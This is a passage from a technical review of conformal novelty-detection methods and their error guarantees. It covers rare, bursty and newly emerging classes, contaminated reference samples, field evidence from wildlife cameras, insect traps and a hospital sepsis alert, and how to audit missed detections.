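The shrinking cut-offs explain this. By 1,000 inputs after an alarm, LORD's cut-off is so small that a value must exceed about 4.5 to raise another alarm, which an anomaly with mean 3 does only about 7% of the time. If the cut-off cannot fall below 0.001, the value has to exceed only 3.1, which such an anomaly does about 46% of the time. Rebjock and colleagues report that their discounted rules, which set such a minimum, kept finding rare anomalies while controlling the discounted FDR.

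Newer rules such as e-LORD mainly relax the assumptions, and they still need a very large calibration sample when aliens are rare.

### WATCH on harmless and harmful changes

Prinster and colleagues tested whether WATCH avoids raising an alarm over a harmless change in the data. They used data from a US survey of medical spending and a neural network whose prediction intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. After 500 of the 3,000 test records, they sampled some kinds of people more often. The standard conformal martingale raised an alarm, although the intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. WATCH estimated weights from the incoming records, and its average wealth over 200 runs stayed below the alarm level. Single runs may still have crossed that level, so this result doesn't give a false alarm rate.

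They also brightened CIFAR-10 images by increasing amounts. At the mildest level, with more than half of the images unchanged, the standard martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. WATCH also raised no alarm at a medium level, with 40% of the images unchanged, but it did at the strongest level, with only 30% unchanged. The results are averaged over five runs.

To test harmful changes, Prinster and colleagues altered how the labels relate to the inputs in three data sets. They compared WATCH with a method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, which monitors how often the intervals miss the true value. Each method had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The table gives the average number of inputs between the change and the alarm, over 200 runs.

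| Data set | WATCH | Standard conformal martingale | Risk tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The martingales were three to five times faster than risk tracking, and adding weights barely slowed them. Their advantage shrank under the weaker guarantee that false alarms are at least 20,000 inputs apart on average, where WATCH needed 102, 156 and 143 inputs and the best version of risk tracking needed 111, 154 and 193.

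No new class appeared in any of these tests, and the delays apply only where true labels arrive promptly.

### Conditional martingales after a long quiet period

The conditional martingales of 2026 apply a penalty to each bet and need no labels. Liu, Prinster and Orabona compared their version, which starts a new portfolio at every input, with the earlier one by Shaer and colleagues when the change comes late.

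In the simulations, scores came from a normal distribution with mean 0, and the mean then either jumped to 1, 1.5 or 2 or drifted upwards. When it jumped to 1 at the start, the earlier method's median delay was 24 inputs. When the same jump came after 4,000 nominal inputs, the median delay was 216. The new method's delay grew by only 2 to 4 inputs each time the nominal period before the jump became 2.7 times as long. After 4,000 nominal inputs, it detected 90% of these jumps within 72 inputs, compared with 245 for the earlier method.

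A further experiment used photographs from ImageNet, with a classifier's uncertainty as the score. After up to 8,000 clean images, every image had one of 15 kinds of severe corruption, such as noise or blur. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the change, the median delay was 51 images for the new method and 245 for the earlier one. When the change came after only 125 clean images, the older methods were faster, because they place no bets during a warm-up period and so lost nothing before the change.

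The false alarm rate stayed below the 5% target in every case except the standard conformal martingale with 4,000 reference images, which reached 10%. This excess may be chance, because the 150 runs combine 15 corruptions with only ten random seeds. If the clean images before the change were the same for every corruption, a 10% rate means that only one of ten distinct sequences raised a false alarm. For the same reason, the low rates of the other methods on ImageNet are weak evidence that they control false alarms, although the simulations also support this.

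The main limitation for novelty detection is that every input after the change came from the new distribution. Suppose instead that only some of the scores shift to a mean of 1. A shifted score exceeds a nominal one 76% of the time, so the average p-value changes by 0.26 times the share of shifted scores. With 1,000 reference inputs, this change exceeds the correction of 0.039 only if more than about 15% of the inputs have shifted. If 5% of the inputs were novel, this monitor would most likely never raise an alarm.

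Neither benchmark contains serial dependence. The simulated scores were independent draws, and consecutive ImageNet photographs do not resemble each other the way insects from the same net do. The only dependence these tests cover comes from reusing the reference set.

### Supplied and estimated weights

Jin and Candès gave the methods the true weights in all their outlier experiments. They did estimate weights in an analysis of an education study, but there they report which students the method selected and no error rate. PULSE estimated its weights from data that contained aliens, but it produces a classifier and an estimate of α instead of conformal p-values. WATCH estimated its weights from data without any new class. None of these experiments estimated weights from a batch that contained aliens and then measured the FDR of the resulting alarms. A survey team that followed the usual recipe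 would estimate its weights from such a batch, and the weights would absorb the aliens.

If an expert identifies a random sample of the catch instead, the precision of the weights depends on the sample size. Suppose stoneflies are 20% of the nominal insects and the expert identifies 400 nominal insects. The measured share will be between 16% and 24% about 95% of the time. By Jin and Candès' theorem on estimated weights, the FDR limit then rises from 10% to at most about 13%. With 100 insects, the measured share will usually be between 12% and 28%, and the limit rises to as much as 18%. The team has to take these insects from outside both the calibration sample and the batch it tests.

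Rare taxa need more labels. A taxon that makes up 1% of the nominal insects will get about four of the 400 labels, give or take two, so its weight could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The theorem uses the largest error over all taxa, so a single rare taxon can double the FDR limit.

When clean data are scarce, the p-values are coarse and noisy even if the weights are correct. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* addresses this problem. Suppose the clean sample for the colder river has only 1,000 insects, ten of them stoneflies with a weight of 20 each. The smallest p-value for any insect that looks like a stonefly is then 20/1,020, or about 2%. With f = 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can flag such an insect only if it flags at least about 20% of the batch. The p-values also vary with which ten stoneflies the team caught. A stonefly in the middle of the higher range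 has a p-value of about 12% on average, but it could be from 6% to 18%.

The software package by Hennhöfer and colleagues can replace the ranks with a smooth curve fitted to the calibration scores, which removes the minimum p-value. They warn that this option does not guarantee valid p-values or FDR control. The package can also train several detectors on different parts of the clean sample, so that every clean insect is used for both training and calibration. This lowers the minimum without a fitted curve, but its guarantees are weaker than those for a separate calibration sample.

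## Calculations and experiments on rare, clustered and gradually emerging classes

Most of the experiments so far drew aliens at random from a fixed group of held-out classes and counted them together. But unknown species in a river may be very rare, arrive in swarms, or first appear after a team has set its threshold.

### Rare classes

If a new species makes up 0.1% of a river's insects, the chance that a random mixed sample of 1,000 contains none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A team needs about 3,000 insects for a 95% chance of catching at least one of that species. If there are ten such species, the chance that 1,000 insects include all ten is 1%. To be 95% sure of catching every species that makes up at least 0.1% of the insects, however many there are, a team needs about 9,900 insects.

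The limit on missed aliens applies to aliens as a group, so it holds even when some alien classes are absent from the mixed sample. In Liu and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet experiment, a mixed sample of 5,263 images with α = 10% contained about 526 aliens from 800 hidden classes. If those classes were equally common, about 414 of them did not appear in the sample. The average recall was still 91.2%, but a method could reach that average while missing every image from 70 of the 800 classes.

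If the miss rate across all aliens is at most η, a species that makes up a share w of the aliens can have a miss rate of up to η/w. With η = 5%, the limit is 10% for a species that makes up half of the aliens, 25% for one that makes up a fifth, and 100%, which is no protection, for one that makes up 5%.

A team could get a guarantee for each species by tightening the limit for the group. To miss at most 5% of any species that makes up at least 5% of the aliens, it has to miss at most 0.25% of all aliens. The sampling error ε must then be a twentieth as large, which takes 400 times as much data. At α = 10%, that means 126 million insects in each sample instead of 315,000. The false alarm rate also rises, from 0.9% to 12% if nominal and alien scores are both normal with a standard deviation of 1 and means 4 apart.

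Liu and colleagues suggest enriching the mixed sample with aliens where possible, because a threshold set on an enriched sample remains valid at other alien fractions. Raising the alien fraction α from 1% to 10% would cut the required sample size by a factor of about 110. But the enrichment has to increase all the alien species in proportion. If a team sampled a pool where one unknown species was abundant, the guarantee would mostly apply to that species.

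Labels give a guarantee for one species at a time. The earlier binomial bound needs 59 labelled members to limit the miss rate to 5%, so for a species that makes up 0.1% of the catch, an expert would have to identify about 59,000 insects. Covering 20 such species at once takes 117 members of each, or about 117,000 identifications. With that many specimens, the team could add the species to the classifier, which was trained on 100 specimens per taxon. Xie and colleagues also note that guarantees for each label typically need many labelled examples per class. They mention a method that groups similar labels and puts rare classes into a common group, but its guarantee for rare classes again holds only on average.

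A survey may only need to learn that a species exists. If the threshold catches 30% of a species' members and ten members arrive independently, the chance of at least one alarm is 97%. Having several chances to detect a species doesn't help when every miss is dangerous, and there Liu and colleagues see little alternative to collecting more data or accepting more false alarms.

### Classes that arrive in bursts

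Suppose a catch of 10,000 contains 1,000 aliens that arrived in 20 swarms of 50. Members of a swarm are of the same species and age, so they tend to score alike. Let ρ be the correlation between two members of a swarm in whether they score below the threshold. For swarms of size b, the 1,000 aliens are worth only

1,000 / (1 + (b − 1)·ρ)

independent ones when a team estimates the miss rate:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of aliens | Standard deviation of an estimated miss rate of 5% |
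|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.7 points |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.7 points |
| 0.5 | 39 | 3.5 points |
| 1 | 20 | 4.9 points |

Uneven swarms are worse. With ρ = 1, one swarm of 500 and 500 solitary aliens are worth about four independent ones.

Theorem 1 assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply to such a catch, and its guarantee can fail by a wide margin. If an average of 20 swarms arrive at random, the number of aliens in the mixed sample has a standard deviation of about 224, compared with 30 for independent draws. With a perfect detector, q = 5%, a very large clean sample and the correct long-run α of 10%, the algorithm misses 22% of the aliens in a season with 1,224 of them. In a season with 776, it raises false alarms on 78% of the nominal insects. With independent draws, a sample with one standard deviation too many aliens would lead to a miss rate of only 8%.

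The bound from labelled aliens also assumes they were sampled independently. If the 59 labelled aliens came from six swarms of identical insects, the chance of wrongly accepting a threshold that misses 5% of swarms would be up to 0.95⁶, or 74%, instead of 4.9%.

The batch limit on the FDR holds even when aliens come in swarms, because Marandon and colleagues' proof allows any dependence among the aliens. Some dependence among nominal inputs is also harmless. Marandon and colleagues simulated scores that all contained the same random shift, as in the earlier example of a shared camera setting. They used 1,000 clean inputs and a batch of 100 inputs, 10% of them alien. With p-values computed from the known nominal distribution, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with Storey's correction greatly exceeded its 20% FDR limit when the shared shift was large. With conformal p-values, the procedure stayed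 within the limit at every strength of correlation. It also found more aliens than with the other p-values, because the shift cancels when the method compares inputs with each other.

Dependence is harmful when groups of nominal insects share something that the groups in the other sample do not. Suppose the 1,000 calibration insects came from 20 nets of 50, and insects in the same net have almost the same score. A nominal insect from a new net outscores all 20 calibration nets with probability 1/21, or 4.8%, but its p-value is then 1/1,001, or 0.1%. In an alien-free catch of 10,000 insects from 200 new nets, the procedure with f = 10% raises alarms whenever at least two nets outscore the whole calibration sample. This happens 83% of the time, and every alarm is false, so the FDR is at least 83% instead of 10%. The miss-rate algorithm also fails, because near the middle of the score range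 20 nets estimate F_0 with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and at α = 10% the formula multiplies this error by nine.

Experiments that split one data set at random hide the problem, because they put insects from every net into both samples.

One remedy is to treat the net as the unit. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) does this for a related problem, selecting units whose unseen outcome is large enough. It requires the groups to be exchangeable with each other and the members to be exchangeable within each group. If every net has the same total weight, the smallest possible p-value with 20 nets is 1/21. To detect aliens that make up 1% of a catch at f = 10%, a team would need about 1,000 nets, regardless of how many insects each net held.

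If each p-value is valid but the p-values may depend on each other in unknown ways, a correction by Benjamini and Yekutieli still limits the FDR. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) recommends it for weighted p-values and for those computed from overlapping time windows. The correction divides f by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 9.8 for a catch of 10,000. An f of 10% then becomes about 1%, and the calibration sample has to be about ten times as large. The correction does not help in the example with 20 nets, because the p-values there are not valid.

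### Using the structure to find more aliens

If aliens are known to arrive in bursts, a moderately strange insect caught in the middle of a burst deserves more suspicion than the same insect at another time. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, use the time, place or group of each input in this way:

1. Pair every insect in the catch with a clean insect that was not used for training or calibration.
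2. Compute a conformal p-value for both members of each pair.
3. Divide both p-values by a weight that is larger at times when aliens seem more common.
4. For a cut-off t, count the pairs in which the caught insect has the smaller value and that value is at most t. Then count the pairs in which the clean insect does.
5. Choose the largest t at which (1 + second count)/(first count) is at most f, and raise an alarm on the caught insects in the first count.

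With weights of 5 during a swarm and 0.5 otherwise, a p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.002 during the swarm and 0.02 at other times. The second count estimates the number of false alarms, because a nominal insect is as likely to have the smaller value as its clean partner. The team may estimate the weights from the catch, as long as swapping the members of a pair would not change the weights. Sun and colleagues prove that the FDR is then at most f. Their guarantee, like that of Marandon and colleagues, allows any dependence among the aliens.

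The method needs an extra clean example to pair with each insect in the catch. Because of the 1 in the numerator, it must raise either no alarms or at least 1/f. With f = 5%, that minimum is 20, so in a catch with only a handful of aliens, the method finds none of them unless it also raises enough false alarms to reach 20.

In simulations with f = 5%, the catch was a sequence of 3,000 inputs. Each input had a 60% or 90% chance of being alien in four short stretches and a 1% chance elsewhere. All the methods kept the FDR below 5%, and the weighted method found more aliens than AdaDetect when both used the same type of score. Sun and colleagues also used records of network traffic with 1,000 attacks, grouped by the hour of the working day. The weights helped more with about 25,000 ordinary connections than with about 9,000. The guarantee requires the nominal data to be exchangeable given the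 time, so here ordinary traffic must not differ between hours.

Testing a whole group at once can reveal aliens even when the evidence for each one is too weak to flag it. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) develops such tests from conformal p-values. If 20 insects from one net have an average p-value of 0.3, perhaps none is suspicious alone. But an average that low would occur only about 0.1% of the time if they were independent nominal insects. It would occur about 30% of the time if they were nearly identical nominal insects from one hatch, so a group test is especially sensitive to dependence among nominal inputs.

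### Classes that appear after the threshold is set

Suppose a threshold misses 5% of the original aliens and every member of a species that arrived after the team collected its mixed sample. If the new species makes up 30% of the aliens, the threshold misses 33.5% of all aliens.

Pooling samples over time helps only partly. Suppose the old aliens make up 1% of the catch all year, while a new species grows steadily from nothing to 1%. The new species then accounts for a third of the aliens in the pooled sample, but half of those caught at the end of December. If the threshold misses none of the old aliens and 15% of the new ones, the miss rate is 5% in the pooled sample and 7.5% at the end of December.

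Labelled aliens from earlier seasons can also make detection worse. Sun and colleagues gave an older method labelled aliens, half of which came from a different distribution than the aliens in the test batch. As the difference grew, it found fewer aliens, until it did worse than ordinary conformal p-values that ignored the labelled aliens. The structure-adaptive method learned its weights from the test batch and did better than ordinary conformal p-values throughout.

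Regularly checking a random sample is a simple alternative. Suppose an expert identifies 300 randomly chosen insects a month, and a new species makes up 0.1% of the catch in the first month and doubles its share every month. The expert has an 88% chance of finding it by the third month and a 99% chance by the fourth, when it makes up 0.8% of the catch.

A separate line of research updates the classifier itself. Mu, Ting and Zhou (2016), in *Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes*, require it to detect and learn new classes while classifying known ones, in the hardest case without any labels after the start. Their method, SENCForest, builds on an Isolation Forest. In each sparse region, it draws a ball around the training examples and treats inputs inside the ball as unusual members of known classes. It stores other inputs in the region in a buffer as candidates for a new class.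 When the buffer is full, SENCForest uses the stored inputs to grow new branches and can then assign later inputs to the new class.

The balls have no proved limit on either error, and false alarms would teach the model a wrong class. With the detector from the first section and α = 1%, a buffer of 300 would hold about 252 nominal insects and 48 aliens.

Komorniczak (2026), in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, compared five methods on simulated streams. Each stream had 40,000 inputs with 50 features and began with two known classes. Komorniczak's own method, OWADD, uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its inputs, and raises an alarm when the reproduction error is unlike those for known classes. ECSMiner and MINAS look for clusters of unfamiliar inputs. The table gives average results for streams in which nine new classes appeared, with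 the generator's setting for class separation at its lowest and highest values:

| Method | Aliens found, low separation | False alarm rate, low separation | Aliens found, high separation | False alarm rate, high separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 73.2% | 52.8% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| ECSMiner | 51.1% | 26.5% | 99.6% | 34.3% |
| Classifier confidence | 47.1% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 4.2% |
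| OWADD | 41.3% | 16.9% | 94.6% | 14.8% |
| MINAS | 4.8% | 2.1% | 87.1% | 2.0% |

No method did well on both errors at low separation. The one-class SVM's false alarm rate results from its setting, which let it reject up to about half of the training data.

In streams with seven new classes, one class was much harder to recognise than the others, and almost all the methods did worse while it was the most common. The results are probably optimistic, because Komorniczak tuned every method's settings for these streams in advance, which a team cannot do for species it has not seen. The streams also contained only sudden changes, and Komorniczak leaves gradual ones to future work.

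### New classes in the clean sample

If experts overlook a new species, its members can end up in the clean sample and make later members look normal. Suppose 1,000 calibration insects include 30 such aliens, and a perfect detector scores all aliens above all nominal insects. At a target false alarm rate of 1%, a new alien raises an alarm only if at most nine calibration insects outscore it. The new alien is equally likely to have any rank among the 31 aliens, so the chance of an alarm is 10/31, or 32%, compared with 100% if the sample were truly clean.

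Batch procedures are even more sensitive to aliens in the calibration sample. If aliens make up a share r of the calibration sample and a share f of the test batch, and score alike in both, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure estimates the share of false alarms among flagged points as at least r/f, even with a perfect detector. In large samples it therefore flags nothing once r exceeds f·α, where α is the target false discovery rate. At α = 5% and f = 10%, it misses every alien if just over 0.5% of the calibration sample is alien.

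The limit on false alarms hardly suffers. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that with n_0 nominal and n_1 alien calibration inputs, the false alarm rate at a target t is at most

t − (n_1/(n_0 + 1))·(1 − t − G),

where G is the expected share of the leaked aliens that score at or below the cut-off. When most leaked aliens score above the cut-off, the false alarm rate falls below its target. In the worst case they all score below it, so G = 1, but even then 5% contamination raises a limit of 1% only to about 1.05%.

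Bashari and colleagues tested several ways to clean such a sample, using small photographs from CIFAR-10 as the nominal data and six other image collections as the sources of aliens. The training data had the same share of leaked aliens as the calibration data. With a target false alarm rate of 1%, the averages were:

| Cleaning method | False alarm rate at 1%, 3% and 5% contamination | Aliens found, relative to no cleaning |
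|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Remove every leaked alien (not possible in practice) | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | 1.17, 1.55, 1.96 |
| Remove the highest-scoring inputs | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 1.66, 2.79, 4.16 |
| Label the 50 highest-scoring inputs and remove the aliens | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 1.17, 1.52, 1.79 |
| Label 50 random inputs and keep only the nominal ones | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0, 0, 0 |

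At 5% contamination, calibrating on a fully clean sample would have detected almost twice as many aliens. Removing the highest-scoring inputs without checking them detected even more, but only because it also removed unusual nominal inputs, which pushed false alarms above the limit. Labelling 50 random inputs failed because the smallest possible p-value with 50 calibration inputs is 1/51, or about 2%, which is above the target.

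Labelling the 50 highest-scoring inputs recovered most of the loss. Bashari and colleagues prove that this keeps the false alarm rate close to its target if the number of labels is at most t·(n + 1), where n is the size of the calibration sample. For 50 labels and t = 1%, that requires about 5,000 calibration inputs. On Shuttle, with t = 2%, they found that the method still met its target with more labels than the theorem covers.

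The method depends on the detector giving the leaked aliens high scores. On Shuttle, the detector got worse at this as its training data became more contaminated, so the 50 labels identified a smaller share of the aliens. A new species that closely resembles a known one would mostly stay in the sample.

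## Field records of whether the assumptions hold

Few field studies are designed to test the assumptions behind a detection guarantee. Ecologists publish how many species a trap recorded or how well a classifier named them, and hospitals publish how often an alert fired, but these numbers are only indirect evidence about the assumptions. The records below come from wildlife cameras, insect traps and hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

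### Errors in the reference sample

*DeepFaune New England*, a 2025 paper, describes a classifier for 24 taxa in trail-camera photographs from northeastern North America. Trained interns labelled most of the regional images, and nobody validated their labels. The developers checked 500 random training images and found five that had an animal label but showed no animal. That is 1%, but with a sample of this size the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

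An empty image in the calibration sample does as much damage as an image of an alien if the detector scores it as highly. By the earlier calculation, if such images made up 1% of the sample and f = 10%, even a perfect detector would find nothing unless aliens made up more than 10% of the batch. The published count covers only empty images, so it doesn't measure how often the interns confused one species with another.

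A correct label can also become wrong later. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) describes camera traps that a community organisation set up in northern Colombia in May 2026. The traps recorded *Coendou vossi*, a porcupine that taxonomists had separated from a group of similar species only in 2025. The organisation's AI tool gave it an outdated name that still appears in public resources. Older photographs of a newly separated species usually stay in image collections under the old name, so a reference sample that was clean when assembled may contain a new class a year later without any change to its images.

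Even an expert may be unable to tell which insects don't belong in a reference sample. Basset, Lamarre and colleagues (2025) looked for cryptic species in 22 insect assemblages on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. A cryptic species is outwardly indistinguishable from a sister species but has a different DNA barcode. They describe cryptic species as common among tropical insects. A team that works from photographs can neither remove these species from its reference sample nor detect them in the catch.

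### Known species at new sites and in new months

SpeciesNet, a classifier for wildlife photographs, learned to recognize about 2,000 species from more than 60 million images. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) points out that it cannot identify a species outside that list. It can also be less accurate on listed species at new sites. Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan (2026), in *Scout*, measured an accuracy of 93.7% at Serengeti sites included in its training data and 69.2% at sites in Malawi's Nkhotakota reserve, which were not included. Every species in the test was on the label list, so new species cannot explain the drop. The comparison cannot separate the effects of vegetation, light, camera placement and a different mix of animals.

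*Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 journal articles on AI for camera traps and found that 62% tested a system beyond its training data, a share that has not risen since 2020. Among systems with results both within and beyond their training data, performance fell by between six and nearly seventy points, with each study using its own measure. Only 35% of the articles reported a field deployment.

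Conditions also change over time at a single site. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, assembled labelled images from 546 fixed cameras, each with at least six months of data, and divided each camera's images into intervals of about 30 days. The backgrounds and the mix of species shifted markedly from one interval to the next. BioCLIP 2, a general model for identifying organisms, exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras and reached 50% to 80% at 162 others.

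Jeon and colleagues also retrained the model on all the images labelled so far at a camera and tested it on the next interval. On 20 cameras, average accuracy fell from 75.8% for the unmodified model to 53.2%. A better training recipe raised it to 82.2%. Very uneven training data caused part of the fall, but it is still a warning for teams planning to use last month's images from the same camera as their clean sample. The results are less informative about rare animals, because the study excluded species with fewer than ten images in an interval and balanced the classes in its test sets.

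None of these studies measured anomaly scores. But most detectors compute the score from a classifier's features or confidence, so a move that lowers the classifier's accuracy by 24 points has probably also changed the nominal score curve F_0. The miss-rate algorithm magnifies any error in that curve.

Insect traps show both kinds of change. For *Insect Identification in the Wild* (2024), Jain, Cunha and colleagues built a training set of about 2.5 million images from museums and citizen scientists, because expert labels for trap images are scarce. In the trap images, insects are small, blurred or overlapping, and the light is different. For *Simultaneous Automated Insect Monitoring Across a Remote Tropical Elevation Gradient With Mothbox* (2026), Szczygieł, Quitmeyer and colleagues placed 19 automatic light traps on a ridge in Panama, between 119 and 1,534 metres above sea level, and got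 usable data from 17. Only 5.2 km separated the lowest trap from the highest, but the numbers of insects and of beetle species both fell with elevation. A clean sample from the foot of the ridge would therefore not represent the insects at the top.

### The sepsis alert that Michigan paused

The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product, scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a fixed threshold. It predicts risk rather than detecting novelty, but it has the same structure as a novelty detector. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported getting too many.

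In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week beginning, relative to first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
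|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many low-risk patients, but that alone cannot account for the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before or ill in a different way.

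Wong and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy, so their count does not distinguish false alerts from correct ones. Some alerts may well have been warranted, as they cite a finding that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Still, the alarm rate at a threshold chosen before the pandemic more than doubled within three weeks.

COVID-19 brought hospitals a new disease and a changed patient population at the same time, and most of the theorems do not apply when both happen together. Wald and Saria, who use this as their motivating example, note that the hospital could not exclude COVID-19 patients because no diagnosis was available when people arrived. The other patients kept changing too, with only urgent cases coming at first and people with long-term needs and planned operations returning later.

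Hospital data also drift without a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model built on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested it on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises research on more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

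### Bursts, lingering insects and repeated patients

Cameras and monitors tend to record the same individual many times. In the Nkhotakota reserve, the cameras described in *Developing custom computer vision models with Njobvu‐AI* took one or three images per trigger and paused for at least a minute between triggers. An antelope that grazes in front of a camera for ten minutes can appear in dozens of images. The researchers chose 20% of their early images at random for validation, so images from the same trigger could end up in both the training and validation sets.

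Detections from light traps are more clustered, because insects stay while the lamp is on. The traps on the Panama ridge ran for five separate one-hour sessions a night and typically took more than 50 photographs per session. A beetle that settled at the start of a session could appear in every photograph from it. The study's 64,352 insect detections come from 49 trap-nights, with 17 traps each running for two or three nights. The detections are also clustered in time, with 40% falling within an hour and a half of sunset.

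Software can follow an insect across photographs and count it once. *Automated monitoring of insects system*, a 2026 paper on a widely shared trap design, notes that this tracking fails when an insect leaves the board and comes back. Even with perfect tracking, all the insects one trap catches in a night would share the same weather, moon and site.

Hospital monitors rescore each patient as new measurements come in. The evaluation of COMPOSER, a sepsis model described later in this section, used more than 6 million time windows from at most 515,720 patients, an average of about 12 or more per patient.

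### New classes that come and go

A guarantee on missed aliens covers only the aliens that the mixed sample represents. COVID-19 is a clear case where such a sample would not have represented the aliens seen at deployment. A mixed sample from November 2019 would have contained no COVID-19 patients, so no threshold set on it could have guaranteed catching them.

There is less evidence for wildlife and insects. In Impiö and colleagues' Finnish freshwater data, 22% of the classes in the 2022 test set were absent from the 2021 data. Some may have reached the sites between the two years, and others may have been there in 2021 but too rare to be recorded. Two years of records are not enough to tell which. Jeon and colleagues report the same difficulty over shorter periods, since a camera may record no animals of a resident species for a month.

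### No usable bound on the alien fraction

The miss-rate algorithm needs an upper bound on α that is barely above the true value. Field records do say a good deal about how many *species* a classifier lacks. Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Insect*, compared the moths in regional training sets with moths recorded in or just around each region but missing from the training data:

| Region | Species in the training data | Local species not in the training data | Share not in the training data |
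|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 2,603 | 458 | 15% |
| Northeastern North America | 2,497 | 617 | 20% |
| Central America | 636 | 1,724 | 73% |

Chen and colleagues collected 197 images on Barro Colorado Island of 133 species outside the training data. They judge that 59 of these species are probably new to science because their DNA differs by more than 1.5% from the closest match in a reference database. On the Panama ridge, a general entomologist could name only 15 of the 142 beetle species, and the other 127 (89%) got provisional names. A specialist might recognise more of them, so the share of undescribed species may be lower than 89%.

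The share of species that are novel can differ from α, the share of trapped insects that belong to novel species. α could be a few percent if the 636 known moth species of Central America are the common ones, or most of the catch if the trap stands in a forest that few photographers visit.

Counting individuals is also difficult because experts often cannot identify the species from a photograph. Jain and colleagues had regional experts label 52,948 insects in photographs from 22 monitoring stations in five countries. Of these, 37,105 (70%) were not moths, so a moth classifier without a preliminary filter would receive mostly irrelevant insects. The experts could name the species of only 5,374 (38%) of the 14,105 moths. The other 62% may be known species in poor photographs, unlisted species, or a mixture.

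For the moths, then, a safe upper bound on α from these labels must be at least 62%. If the true value is 10% and q = 5%, the formula from the section on mixed samples gives a false alarm rate of at least 94%, even for a perfect detector.

### Adversaries

The assumption of no adversary is reasonable for moths, antelopes and patients because they do not study a detector and adjust to it, though there are no records with which to check the assumption. It fails in network security, where an intruder chooses the inputs and may try several before one gets past the detector.

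### How an audit would count the misses

In the wildlife monitoring system that Rastikerdar and colleagues built, a small classifier on the camera sends unfamiliar animals to a large model in the cloud, which names them so that the classifier can learn them. If the classifier mistakes a new species for a familiar one, it sends nothing, so the system loses the chance to correct the error and the classifier does not learn the species. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that labels after deployment are often expensive, and may not be available at all for models that predict future events.

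Where labels do arrive, they can show that a model missed many cases. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, cites an external validation of the Epic sepsis model at a large academic centre. The model had an AUC of 0.63, alerted on 18% of all hospitalisations and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Researchers could count those misses because hospital records later show who developed sepsis, but the records have no entry for whether a patient belongs to a class that the training data lacked.

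As a substitute, a team could run its detector on the field photographs in *TerraIncognita* (2025) of insects that are probably new to science, and count how many raise no alarm. The result would cover only insects that someone has already recognised as unusual, and novel insects that nobody has noticed are probably harder to detect.

A team that wants the miss rate of its own deployment has to look at inputs that raised no alarm:

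1. Check every alarm and count the true ones, A.
2. Draw a random sample of k inputs from the U that raised no alarm.
3. Have an expert identify each of them without seeing the classifier's answer.
4. If x of them are alien, estimate the number of missed aliens as M = U·x/k and the miss rate as M/(M + A).

The method does not need α. The detector from the first section misses 5% of aliens and falsely flags 5% of nominal insects. Over ten seasons and 100,000 insects, 1% of them alien, it would catch 950 aliens and miss 50. The 94,100 unflagged insects would include those 50, or about one alien in 1,900.

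To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 10%, the team would have to rule out 106 or more missed aliens. If there were that many, a random sample of 2,700 unflagged insects would include at least one of them 95% of the time, so an audit of that size that finds none is enough. But the detector actually missed 50 aliens, so about three in four such audits would find at least one and fail the detector, even though it meets the standard.

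A larger sample can tolerate some finds. With about 15,100 insects, the team can accept the detector if at most ten are alien, and a detector that misses 5% passes about four times in five. The sizes depend strongly on α:

| Alien fraction α | Audit size if no alien is allowed | Audit size if up to ten are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 1,400 |
| 1% | 2,700 | 15,100 |
| 0.1% | 27,000 | 152,500 |
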